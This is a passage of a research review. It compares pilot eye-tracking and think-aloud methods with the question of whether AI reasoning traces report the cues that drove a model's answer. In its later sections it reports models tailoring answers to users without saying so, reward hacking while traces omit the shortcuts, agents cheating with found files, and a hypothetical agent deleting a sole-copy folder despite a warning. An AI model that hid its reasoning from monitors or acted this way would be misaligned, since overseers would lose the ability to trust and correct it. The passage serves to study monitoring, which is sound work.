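| Questions during the flight | The pilot can report the cue at that moment | The question prompted the pilot to look |
| Questions after the flight | The pilot registered and remembered the cue | The pilot worked it out from what happened next |
| Knowledge test | The pilot knows what the cue means | The pilot knew but didn't apply the knowledge, or learned it during the flight |

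Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the "gold standard", because someone who responds correctly has probably completed all the earlier stages. They add that researchers should still check whether the pilot understood the mode. A pilot who routinely reselects the descent mode before every descent would have succeeded in the 2007 study without reading the label. A missing action is much less informative, because a failure at any stage could produce it.

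Remarks work best when they are part of the pilot's normal duties. Mumaw and Billman also suggest asking pilots to say why they are taking each action. This would produce more speech, but "why" questions are safer to ask after the flight.

Sarter describes a 2001 study by Diez and others that combined gaze data with questions during the flight. The researchers interrupted five pilots six times and asked them to recall as much as they could about the flight. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position accurately. They also knew whether the autopilot had a mode engaged, but often couldn't say which one, especially in vertical navigation. They tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the indications they later recalled, though with only five pilots this is weak evidence about fixation length. A pilot might also know that the aircraft is holding its altitude without remembering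 the exact label, so it would be useful to ask what the aircraft will do next as well.

### When two measures disagree

When the measures disagree, a researcher should ask what the pilot must have known to produce each result. Counting how many measures support each conclusion would be a mistake, because they test different stages at different times. A specific, correct remark is usually stronger evidence than a missing fixation.

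A pilot may say "VNAV ALT" aloud although the eye tracker recorded no look at the mode label. The pilot could have read the label during a gap in the recording, heard the mode from the other pilot, or assumed it after pressing a button. In the last case, the pilot has reported the mode they expected and may not have registered the active one. A researcher can test for this by displaying a label that differs from the mode the pilot has just selected.

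In the opposite case, a pilot looks at the label but can't name the mode a few seconds later. The error then arose at the "registered or retained" stage, as it did for the drivers who fixated a motorcycle but couldn't report it.

Knowledge test results can conflict with a pilot's actions in either direction. A pilot who didn't respond to VNAV ALT during the flight but explains it correctly afterward may never have registered the label, or may not have thought through its consequences. The correct explanation makes a lack of knowledge less likely, but doesn't show that the pilot used that knowledge during the flight. If a pilot sets the right mode and then explains it wrongly, the trial is a success for safety, but it isn't evidence that the pilot understood the mode. Including it among the correct trials would make it harder to compare pilots who understood the cue with those who didn't.

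### Crews and callouts

Airliners have two pilots, so one can notice what the other misses. Crews are expected to call out mode changes as part of normal flying, and researchers can compare these callouts with the pilots' gaze.

In 2006, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker studied both in simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. Sarter reports that the 12 flights included 418 mode changes. Pilots looked at the mode display within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and 10 to 20 seconds after another 13%. They never visually checked about 40%. The researchers concluded that crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the mode display.

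The 40% is probably the average of the two pilots' miss rates, not the share of changes that both missed. The pilot flying the aircraft checked 56% of the changes and the other pilot checked 65%, so they missed 44% and 35%, which average about 40%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). If they tended to miss the same changes, the figure could be as high as 35%.

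The two pilots' misses may overlap. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that the monitoring pilot's attention paralleled the flying pilot's instead of complementing it. But the pattern may depend on the phase of flight. The studies Sarter reviewed suggest that the pilots watch different instruments during take-off and similar ones during the approach.

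Callouts are most useful for changes that the autopilot makes by itself. Pilots had triggered 247 of the 418 changes, and someone who has just pressed a button can announce the new mode without looking. To announce any of the other 171, a pilot would have had to notice the label or infer the change from the aircraft's behaviour. Pilots didn't look at those changes significantly more often, although they would seem to have more need to check them.

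A later NASA study, Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, also suggests that mode changes don't attract much attention. In more than 230 simulated approaches by ten crews, pilots looked at the mode display slightly less often in the five seconds before and after a change than during the rest of the flight. They did look at it regularly, but it shows only the current modes, so a pilot who looks after a change has to remember the previous label to realise that it has changed.

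Requiring callouts doesn't guarantee that pilots will notice problems. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) points out that accidents linked to lapses in monitoring continued after airlines introduced altitude callouts. The callouts may still have prevented some accidents.

Researchers should also compare pilots only with others in the same role. Dolan (2026) reports in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* that researchers could tell the flying pilot from the monitoring pilot by gaze alone. If most of the misses came from one role and most of the correct responses from the other, a normal difference in gaze between the roles could look like the cause of an error.

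In a report funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Sarter concludes that researchers know little about what effective scanning looks like, for individual pilots or for crews. Most of the 20 eye-tracking studies in the review recorded only one pilot at a time. Most also reported averages, and only two gave insight into the order in which pilots looked at their instruments. Some researchers hope to use microsaccades, the tiny eye movements people make during a fixation, to tell whether someone has noticed what they are looking at. This method needs more validation and very fast trackers, which take around 1,200 measurements a second. For now, Sarter recommends combining gaze data with what pilots do and say.

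### Remedies as a test of the assigned stage

If pilots mostly fail to notice wrong modes, a more visible display should reduce the errors, and lessons about what the modes mean should make little difference. If they mostly fail to understand the modes, the lessons should help more. Researchers can therefore use a remedy to test whether they assigned the errors to the right stage, provided that the remedy affects only that stage.

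The best evidence on visibility comes from experiments with mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, compared the standard mode display with two displays that pilots could notice in their peripheral vision. Pilots using either of these detected more changes and responded faster, without doing worse at their other tasks.

In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter reviews this experiment and another in which pilots felt a vibration on the wrist when the mode changed. Those pilots detected nearly all the changes even when they were busy, whereas pilots with the more visible displays still missed a considerable number. The vibration carried almost no information about what a mode does, so it must have helped mainly by getting pilots to notice the change. However, the pilots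 knew they had to detect mode changes, so the experiment may underestimate how often pilots miss them in ordinary flying.

The cues in these experiments came in two versions, for two kinds of mode change, and pilots rarely confused them. They misidentified one of 576 changes with the visual cues and seven of 168 with the vibrations. But telling two signals apart is much easier than predicting what an autopilot mode will do. The experiments didn't test that kind of understanding, which is what mattered for the missed descent.

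Other new displays affect more than one stage. Li and colleagues put a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading to highlight active modes. The border makes a mode change easier to notice and shows which part of the flight it affects. Their 20 participants had shorter fixations and reported less mental demand with the borders. Li and colleagues conclude that the design improves awareness, but fixation lengths and workload ratings don't establish that people noticed or understood more mode changes.

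*Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) began with a survey in which pilots reported that the automation often surprised them. In the simulator experiment that followed, pilots performed better after training on the logic of vertical guidance, and improved more when they also had a new mode display that described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. The results fit the idea that pilots lacked knowledge. But no group had the new display without the training, so the experiment can't show how much the display would have helped untrained pilots.

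*The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) reports a NASA study of monitoring training that used the same simulator sessions Zaal and colleagues analysed for gaze. Between two sessions, the 19 first officers had an hour of training in anticipating what they would need to know, looking for the relevant information, and sharing it with the other pilot. Their average score on the monitoring challenges rose from 2.80 to 3.23 out of 4, and 13 of the 19 improved.

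The improvement could have come from practice, because every pilot had flown two scenarios before the training and there was no untrained group for comparison. It also appeared mainly in the harder pair of scenarios, where pilots who flew them before training averaged 2.51 and those who flew them after averaged 3.28. In the easier pair, the averages were 3.17 before training and 3.19 after. These comparisons are between different pilots, and Billman and colleagues found no significant interaction between training and the order of the scenarios, so the apparent difference between the pairs may be chance.

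Even if the training caused the higher scores, they wouldn't show which stage had failed, because pilots who learn to plan ahead may look at the right display sooner, understand it better and speak up more readily. Six of the 15 challenges involved a wrong mode, and success on these ranged from five of 16 pilots to all 18, so a single average for "wrong modes" would hide the differences between them.

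A more direct test would repeat the missed descent with four groups of pilots. One would have a highlighted label, another a short lesson on VNAV ALT, a third both, and the last neither. On a randomly chosen half of each group's flights, the researcher would hide the display shortly before the top of descent and ask several questions, including which mode was active. The highlight should mainly increase the share of pilots who can name the mode. Among those who can, the lesson should increase the share who expect the aircraft to stay level and who switch to VNAV PTH. Comparing flights with and without questions would show whether the questions prompted pilots to act. If the lesson also led more pilots to look at the label, that would suggest some had failed to look because they didn't know it mattered.

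## Whether an AI model's reasoning trace reports the cue that mattered

For the pilots who missed the descent, researchers could compare a gaze recording with what each pilot said and did. An AI model has no gaze to record, so when it overlooks a warning, researchers have its actions, the information it received and often its reasoning trace. They need to know how much they can learn from the trace about what the model did with the warning.

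### How a trace differs from thinking aloud

A reasoning trace looks like a concurrent think-aloud report. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to human "thinking out loud", in which the steps people speak feed back into their reasoning. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in traces and final solutions by type of thinking. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces and 5.4% of those in the solutions. Like a think-aloud report, the trace keeps some of the checking and backtracking that a final solution leaves out.

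This resemblance is weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing and can imitate how people sound when they think. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models wrote the next remark for students who were thinking aloud while working on problems. The subtitle calls the models "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". The experiment tested imitations of students, not the models' own traces, but it shows that text can read like thinking aloud and still differ from what people say.

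The biggest difference between a reasoning trace and a think-aloud report is that the trace helps produce the answer. Ericsson and Simon wanted speech to leave people's thinking unchanged, whereas developers have models write traces because the writing improves the answers. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) recommends large comparisons of people's reasoning with and without speech, to test whether speaking changes what they do. The same comparison in a model measures how much the trace contributes to the answer. Because removing the trace changes the process, there is no silent version of the same process to check the trace against.

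Training also shapes the trace. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), prominent published training methods mostly reward a model for its final answer and don't check the reasoning. Training therefore favours text that leads to right answers, whether or not it describes how the model reached them. A radiologist's think-aloud report doesn't go through thousands of adjustments based on whether the diagnosis was right.

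Finally, researchers have no independent record for a model like the one eye tracking provides for a person. They can tell from a log that a file containing the warning entered the model's input, which is roughly like knowing that a motorcycle was in the driver's view. But the whole file enters at once, and researchers have no agreed measure for a single line that corresponds to a driver's fixation on the motorcycle.

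Some of the conditions that make think-aloud reports useful therefore carry over to traces, and others don't.

| Ericsson and Simon's condition | Does it hold for a trace? |
|---|---|
| People report during the task, before they know the outcome | Yes, but an explanation that the model writes afterwards is a retrospective report |
| People voice their thoughts without explaining them to anyone | Partly, since nobody has to ask for reasons, but training may favour text that looks good to a grader |
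| Speaking doesn't change the sequence of thoughts | No, because later steps depend on the text |
| People report what is in short-term memory | Unclear, because the model can use its earlier text, but the computation behind each new word may not appear there |
| Silence doesn't prove that a person missed something | Yes, a model can use a cue without mentioning it |

### Mentioning a cue, deciding to use it and depending on the trace

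Suppose a model has read a county official's emails, which show conservative views. The official asks whether the county should resettle a group of refugees, and the model advises against it. People often ask whether the reasoning trace in such a case is "faithful", a word that covers several questions with different tests.

| Question | How to test it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trace mention the cue? | Look for the emails or the official's views | The model may have mentioned the views without using them |
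| Does it state a decision to act on the cue? | Look for a remark such as "I'll lean towards the official's position" | The answer might have been the same without that decision |
| Does the answer depend on the trace? | Change or shorten the trace and see whether the answer changes | Something the trace doesn't mention may also have influenced the answer |

Researchers usually test whether a trace reports the cue that mattered by planting one. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B and the trace doesn't mention the hint, they score the trace as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied it to newer reasoning models in 2025. Both found that models often followed a hint that their traces didn't mention.

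The logic is the same as in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on people, but a researcher can rerun a model many times from the same starting point, and the model has no memory of its earlier answers. A pilot who flies the same flight again with one label changed will remember the first flight. The researcher still needs repeated runs, because a model's answer can change by chance.

Lanham and colleagues studied the third question in 2023. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased the text, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer when the second half of its trace is removed, it probably didn't need that half. The researchers found evidence that traces may not reflect what produced the answer, especially in larger models.

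A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. The model might write that it will follow the official's views when it would have opposed resettlement anyway. Or its answer might depend heavily on a trace that lists practical objections to resettlement but never mentions that the emails led the model to look for them.

### FACE-Eval

Most planted-cue tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent also gets information from files, emails and web pages it opens with its tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built FACE-Eval to test whether a cue's location affects what the trace reports about it.

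Gema and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which the user might favour one of two sides, for example liberal or conservative. The cue revealed the user's preference, either in an explicit summary or through raw material, such as a set of Slack messages, from which the model had to infer it. The same cue text appeared in the user's message in some versions and in the result of a tool call in others. These variations, combined with both sides and five types of source, gave 5,000 prompts with a cue, plus 100 without one. The researchers ran each prompt three times on each of 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

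A model that couldn't work out the preference would have nothing to report. In a separate test of this ability, 11 of the models saw each cue on its own and had to say which side it pointed to. Each was right more than 80% of the time. Like the knowledge test after the flight, this shows that the models could understand the cues, but not that they did so during the main task. Four models, all among the five largest, didn't take this test.

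FACE-Eval asks for more than a mention. A language model acting as a judge read each trace without the answer, and decided whether the trace stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. The same judge read the answers without the traces, and decided whether each one took the preferred side. This gives two rates:

cue-following rate = answers that take the preferred side / answers given with a cue

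verbalized commitment rate = answers that take the preferred side and whose trace states the decision / answers that take the preferred side

Together they give the rate at which models follow the cue without a stated decision:

unverbalized adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

Suppose a model follows the cue in 500 of 1,000 answers (0.50) and states its decision to do so in 300 of those 500 (0.60). The other 200 follow the cue without stating the decision, so the model's unverbalized adoption is 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20.

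Both rates are necessary. If another model follows the cue only 10% of the time and states the decision in 20% of those answers, its unverbalized adoption is 0.08, even though its traces are much less informative when the cue matters. The two OLMo models showed this pattern with tool results, rarely following the cue and rarely stating a decision.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. Unverbalized adoption, in which an answer matches the preference without a stated decision, was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results, depending on the model. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. This is a problem for anyone investigating an agent, because agents find many of their critical cues in files and messages that nobody has summarised for them.

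Across all the models, the cue-following rates ranged from 0.43 to 0.58 in the four combinations of location and explicitness, but they may overstate the cues' influence. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting an answer only if the same model took no firm position when it saw the scenario without a cue. But a model's answers vary between runs, so some may still have matched the cue by chance. In those cases, a trace that didn't mention a decision to follow the cue would be accurate. If cues in tool results also influence answers less, chance matches could explain part of the gap between channels. Comparing how often the model takes the liberal side after a liberal cue and after a conservative one would measure the influence more directly.

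Automated judges add more uncertainty. A second judge from another company reproduced the main pattern, but it counted more stated decisions for every model and ranked some models differently. Agreement between the two judges was about 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Both used the same instructions, so they could make the same mistake. For example, both might count "the user prefers" as a sign of tailoring more readily than "the notes suggest". Human coders who didn't know where each cue had appeared could test for this.

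### Asking the model to report more

If models merely have a habit of not citing their tools, an instruction should fix it. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and say how it shaped the answer. The gap between channels narrowed in seven of the 15 models and widened in four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because unverbalized adoption rose for cues in the user's message, so the smaller gap is little evidence of better reporting.

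This instruction resembles Ericsson and Simon's Level 3 because it asks for explanations. The models may have produced more formal citations without recording more of the decisions that mattered.

When GPT-OSS-120B went from medium to high reasoning effort, unverbalized adoption fell by 0.05 to 0.12, but two larger models showed no consistent fall. Even the fall in GPT-OSS may have occurred only because longer traces gave the judge more text in which to find a stated decision.

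Gema and colleagues also tested how much a trace helps someone who can already see the answer. They had another model, the monitor, score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. An answer that followed the cue should score higher than one that didn't or one given without a cue. When the monitor saw both the trace and the answer, this happened 71% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The trace added only one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and had no detectable benefit when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points from the trace in both cases.

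Human speech can add information too. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) found that adding think-aloud reports to behavioural data significantly improved computer models' predictions of people's decisions. The tasks are too different to conclude that speech is more informative than a trace. But comparing predictions with and without the words is a good way to find out how much speech or a trace contributes.

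### Explanations of text inserted into a trace

The FACE-Eval researchers had to infer whether the model had used the cue. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided that inference in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by writing the cue into the trace themselves. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. With unaltered traces, the models included Albert Einstein over 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the trace, written as if by the model, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. The reason was either plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name) or extreme (the model hated humans and Einstein was human).

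They did this for 50 lists, 100 times per model with each kind of reason. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the missing item, and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Kept the item: extreme reason | Kept the item: plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
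| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The first two columns of results are strong evidence that answers can depend on the trace. The query stayed the same, so the inserted sentence must have caused the large drop from 99%. The drop doesn't show that the models normally depend on every sentence they write, since a blunt instruction to leave something out is unusually hard to ignore.

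The other columns show that a later explanation can be badly wrong even when the trace contains the real influence. A common explanation was that the list was meant to cover a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, but the disclosure rates show only that the explanations left out the inserted reason. A model may generate the most plausible-sounding justification for a list without drawing on what it wrote earlier, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have done.

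DeepSeek's 35% disclosure rate for the plausible reason may be too low. The reported number of follow-up questions equals the total number of lists with an inserted reason, so it seems to include cases where the model kept the item and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek left the item out of only 56% of its lists after the plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from those lists, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of them. The same adjustment raises its rate for the extreme reason only from 5% to 7%, so the main result still holds.

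An investigator who read the trace would have found the inserted reason in every case. After an agent makes a mistake, reading what the model wrote before it acted is therefore better than asking it for an explanation, just as a concurrent report usually preserves more than a retrospective one. Hao and colleagues tested only open models because the companies that make closed models don't publish the full traces. Outsiders who investigate an error by a closed model may have to rely on its explanation.

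### Finding the steps that mattered

Even a complete trace may not show a reader which of its steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model from different points in its own reasoning. At each point they had it finish the problem 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

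importance = probability of the original answer after the step − probability before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The first remark, about the problem set-up, left the probability unchanged, while the second, about a point's coordinates, raised it from about 52% to 94%. A reader could easily have judged the two remarks equally important.

Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable ones beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A model they trained for the task did much better on wrong answers than on right ones. This is somewhat encouraging for the study of errors, though the test used mathematics problems and small models, and the readers were language models rather than people.

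They also found that a small model was likely from the first step to reach the correct answer in 61% of its responses with extended reasoning, compared with 24% without it. They conclude that extended reasoning led to more problems being effectively solved before the response began. This goes too far, because the model still wrote out its reasoning each time they restarted it and may have needed that reasoning to reach the answer.

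### Correct answers with invalid traces

Researchers who want matched trials with correct responses may assume that a right answer means sound reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues tested this assumption with artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Each problem describes quantities that depend on each other, such as the number of organs in each manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh. A trace is valid if it defines every quantity before using it, uses the right quantities at each step, contains no arithmetic errors, and ends with the requested quantity.

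Small models, with 124 million parameters, were trained only on valid traces. On problems like those in training, their correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces contained no errors of form or arithmetic, so someone checking only the sums wouldn't have noticed anything wrong. For example, a trace might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still get the right total because both numbers are 21.

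A trace that uses the wrong quantity could still be faithful, because the model may have used that quantity and reached the right answer by chance. The experiment tests whether the written steps justify the answer, not whether they record how the model reached it. Medical students also reach some correct diagnoses through faulty reasoning, which doesn't show that they misreported their reasoning.

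In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that belonged to different problems. The model never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of the problems in the training range. Most of its correct answers were to short problems. On the longest problems in that range, its accuracy fell to 20%, not far above the 15% it could have scored by always answering zero. So a model can solve problems while writing an irrelevant trace, at least when the problems are short.

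A trace's smoothness is no better as a guide to whether its answer is correct. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, tested seven models on four sets of problems and used a program to check their traces for contradictions between consecutive sentences. Across the 28 combinations of model and problem set, fewer contradictions did not correlate significantly with more correct answers. With 28 observations, only a correlation stronger than about 0.37 would have been significant, so a weaker one remains possible.

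### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

The best argument for relying on traces is that some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard language model performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each piece of text it produces, which isn't enough for a search whose length depends on the problem. If the model writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps and continue for as long as the search requires. If a cue matters only through those written steps, the trace should contain some sign of it.

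Korbak and colleagues made this argument for monitoring AI systems in 2025, but warned that the opportunity was fragile. Emmons and colleagues tested it the same year and found that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed written reasoning to do the task. An analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, used more complex hints than the earlier studies. Du and colleagues summarise both studies as evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well.

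This also helps to explain the less favourable results. A model doesn't need several steps to agree with an expert who says the answer is B, so it can follow the cue without mentioning it in the trace. Gema and colleagues accept that many of their own cues may be this simple. If so, the model can report those cues in the trace but doesn't need the trace to use them.

Unfortunately, many critical cues are also simple. An agent needs little reasoning to understand a line that says "don't delete this database". But it might have to reason at length to discover that the database it is about to delete is the one in the warning, and its trace should reveal more about that discovery than about how much weight it then gave the warning. Think-aloud theory makes a similar prediction for people.

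Later studies support relying on traces in some situations but not in others. Gema and colleagues describe work by Thaman (2026) on agents that could cheat by using files they found while working. In 72% of the cases where an agent cheated, its trace contained an explicit rationale for doing so. They also describe an experiment by Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), who presented a cue either as an instruction to act on it secretly or as a casual aside. A monitor that read the traces detected 60% to 94% of the changes in behaviour after the instruction. In two of the four settings, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower after the aside. The influence was easier to detect in those settings when the prompt asked the model to hide it, perhaps because the instruction gave the model something to reason about.

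The argument from necessity also depends on how developers build their models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. If a model can do more computation before it writes anything, a longer chain of reasoning can stay out of the trace.

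### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case in which training made traces less informative. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model. In some solutions, the model reward hacked, meaning it used a shortcut to get a high score without properly doing the task.

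During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, but features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning led the model to mention shortcuts less.

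Much of the 61% may reflect fewer or vaguer words about each shortcut rather than a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46. An investigator who searched the traces for suspicious terms could have missed cases that a careful reader would have found.

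Google's starting figure is also evidence in favour of traces. The model's traces mentioned almost 89% of its shortcuts at the start of training and still mentioned 64% at the end.

A common training penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, may have a similar effect. In experiments reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model trained with this penalty learned to cheat on its tasks while its trace described an honest attempt to solve them, possibly because the original model wrote about honest attempts and keeping that text incurred no penalty.

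In both Google's case and reactivity in people, observing the reasoning interferes with the evidence it provides, but the mechanisms differ. Reactivity comes from having to speak at all, even if nobody cares what people say. In Google's run, training acted on the report's content, and the report changed. A closer human comparison is an airline that disciplines pilots for admitting mistakes on the cockpit recording. It would probably hear fewer admissions, whether or not its pilots made fewer mistakes.

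The remedies also differ, because a researcher can correct a student who starts explaining instead of thinking aloud, but a model that has learned to leave something out will keep doing so in every later run. Telling a model that someone will read its reasoning is more like ordinary reactivity, since it happens within a session. Gema and colleagues tried this, and it changed the gap between user messages and tool results by at most 0.07 in any model. That is reassuring about adding one sentence to a prompt, but it doesn't measure the effect of months of training.

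Researchers can measure an eye tracker's accuracy in the same session as the error. The nearest equivalent for a reasoning trace is to test the same model with planted cues of the same kind and in the same place as the one it missed, and to find out whether its training ever scored the reasoning. Outsiders can run the test on any model whose trace they can read, but they depend on developers to disclose whether training scored the reasoning.

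## Locating the failed stage in an AI agent's run

When an agent deletes something it shouldn't have, researchers can read its reasoning trace and the log, question copies of the model, and rerun the task with the warning changed. These checks provide evidence about different stages, as gaze, speech and knowledge tests do for pilots.

### Seven checks on a failed run

1. Check in the log that the warning entered the model's context (the text it receives as input) and was still there when the agent acted.
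2. Show the model the warning on its own and ask what it means.
3. Copy the run as it stood just before the harmful action, and ask the copy what the action would lead to.
4. Ask a separate copy whether that consequence would be acceptable.
5. Remove the warning, or make it more explicit, and rerun the task many times.
6. Restart the original run from successive steps to find where the harmful action became likely.
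7. Compare the results with the trace.

In some cases, the log alone is enough to identify the failed stage. The harness, which is the software that builds the model's context and runs its tools, may shorten or summarise earlier text during a long run. If the harness dropped the warning before the deletion, the agent failed to retain the cue, and the remedy is to change the harness.

Investigators should also check the log to confirm that the agent produced the outcome. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs by one system, a content filter had stopped the agent that coordinates the others. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labellers had blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25. Those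 agents may have made mistakes earlier, but the printed answer isn't evidence that they did.

Asking the model about the warning in isolation is a knowledge test, like the reading check Gema and colleagues ran on their planted cues. It tests whether the model can understand the warning, but doesn't show whether it did during the run.

The third and fourth checks need separate questions because they test different stages. An agent that expects a backup to survive has made the wrong prediction, while one that expects permanent loss and goes ahead has discounted the warning. The wording has to be neutral, as in "What will be left after this command?" Asking "Is it acceptable to destroy the only copy?" suggests the answer.

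Questioning a copy leaves the original run undisturbed, which is impossible with a pilot. But the warning is still in the copy's context, so this is like questioning a pilot without hiding the display. The question may prompt the model to use a line it had ignored, so a wrong answer is more informative than a right one.

### An invented example: the deleted folder

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. In a folder of interview recordings, the agent opens a notes file that reads "Sole copy, not mirrored". Eleven steps later, it deletes the folder. The log shows that the line stayed in the agent's context throughout.

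The researchers build a replica of the server, so that no real data is at risk, and restart the agent just before it opens the file. They run it 100 times with the original warning, 100 times with a line of similar length about the audio format, and 100 times with a more explicit warning: "This folder holds the only copy of the recordings. Deleting it will destroy them permanently." The explicit warning doesn't forbid the deletion, because an agent might obey an order without understanding the reason for it.

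The agent deleted the folder in 84 runs without the warning, 79 with the original warning and 12 with the explicit one. The deletion rate was 5 percentage points lower with the original warning than without it (95% confidence interval about −6 to 16), so that warning may have had no effect. The explicit wording reduced the rate by a further 67 points (57 to 77). The agent can respond to the information, but rarely did so when the file contained the phrase "sole copy".

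The other checks narrow down the reason. This is agent A in the table. The other three agents delete the folder about as often as A does when they see the original warning, but for different reasons.

| Result out of 100 | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder, warning removed | 84 | 84 | 85 | 83 |
| Deletes the folder, original warning | 79 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
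| Deletes the folder, explicit warning | 12 | 14 | 77 | 76 |
| Explains the original warning correctly on its own | 96 | 31 | 97 | 96 |
| Predicts permanent loss just before deleting | 22 | 18 | 95 | 93 |
| Answers that permanent loss is acceptable | 3 | 4 | 88 | 4 |
| Most likely failure | Not read, or forgotten | Misread | Discounted | Unclear |

Agent A understands the warning when shown it in isolation and objects to permanent loss, but it usually doesn't predict that loss during the task. It probably failed either to register the warning or to retain it. The researchers can tell which by asking the same question immediately after the agent opens the file. If 90 of 100 copies predict permanent loss at that point, the agent lost track of the warning during the next eleven steps. If only 25 do, it probably never registered the warning.

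Agent B usually gets the meaning wrong even when it has nothing else to read. It may interpret "not mirrored" as describing the audio. Clearer wording solves the problem for both agents, so we can't tell them apart from the deletion rates alone.

Agent C predicts the loss and calls it acceptable, which is the best evidence of discounting. The agent may still have a defensible reason, such as a notice in the company's instructions that all recordings have expired. The researchers should read the rest of the context before calling this an error.

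Agent D gives the right answers but still deletes the folder. The questions may have made it use a warning that it would otherwise have ignored. It may also have given the warning too little weight, in which case its answer about what is acceptable doesn't describe how it acts. The explicit version hardly helped, so unclear wording is an unlikely cause, but the agent could still have failed either to register the warning or to give it enough weight. The trace is most useful for deciding between these two. If agent D often writes "only copy, but the user needs the space" before deleting, the case that it registers the warning but discounts it becomes much stronger.

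Real results will often be less extreme. If the original warning had cut agent A's deletions from 84 to 40, the 60 runs in which the agent did not delete the folder would be matched trials, and the researchers could compare their traces with those of the other 40.

### Restarting from the step that went wrong

Suppose agent A's trace contains the remark "These are exports, so the originals must be somewhere else." Someone who read only the trace would conclude that the agent had misread the warning and that this caused the deletion.

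The researchers restart the run 100 times from each of three points. The agent deletes the folder in 78 of the runs restarted just after it opens the file, 80 of those restarted just before the remark, and 97 of those restarted just after the remark. The remark made the deletion more likely, but the agent would probably have deleted the folder without it. The researchers therefore have to look for the cause earlier in the run, for instance in a plan to clear the largest folders first.

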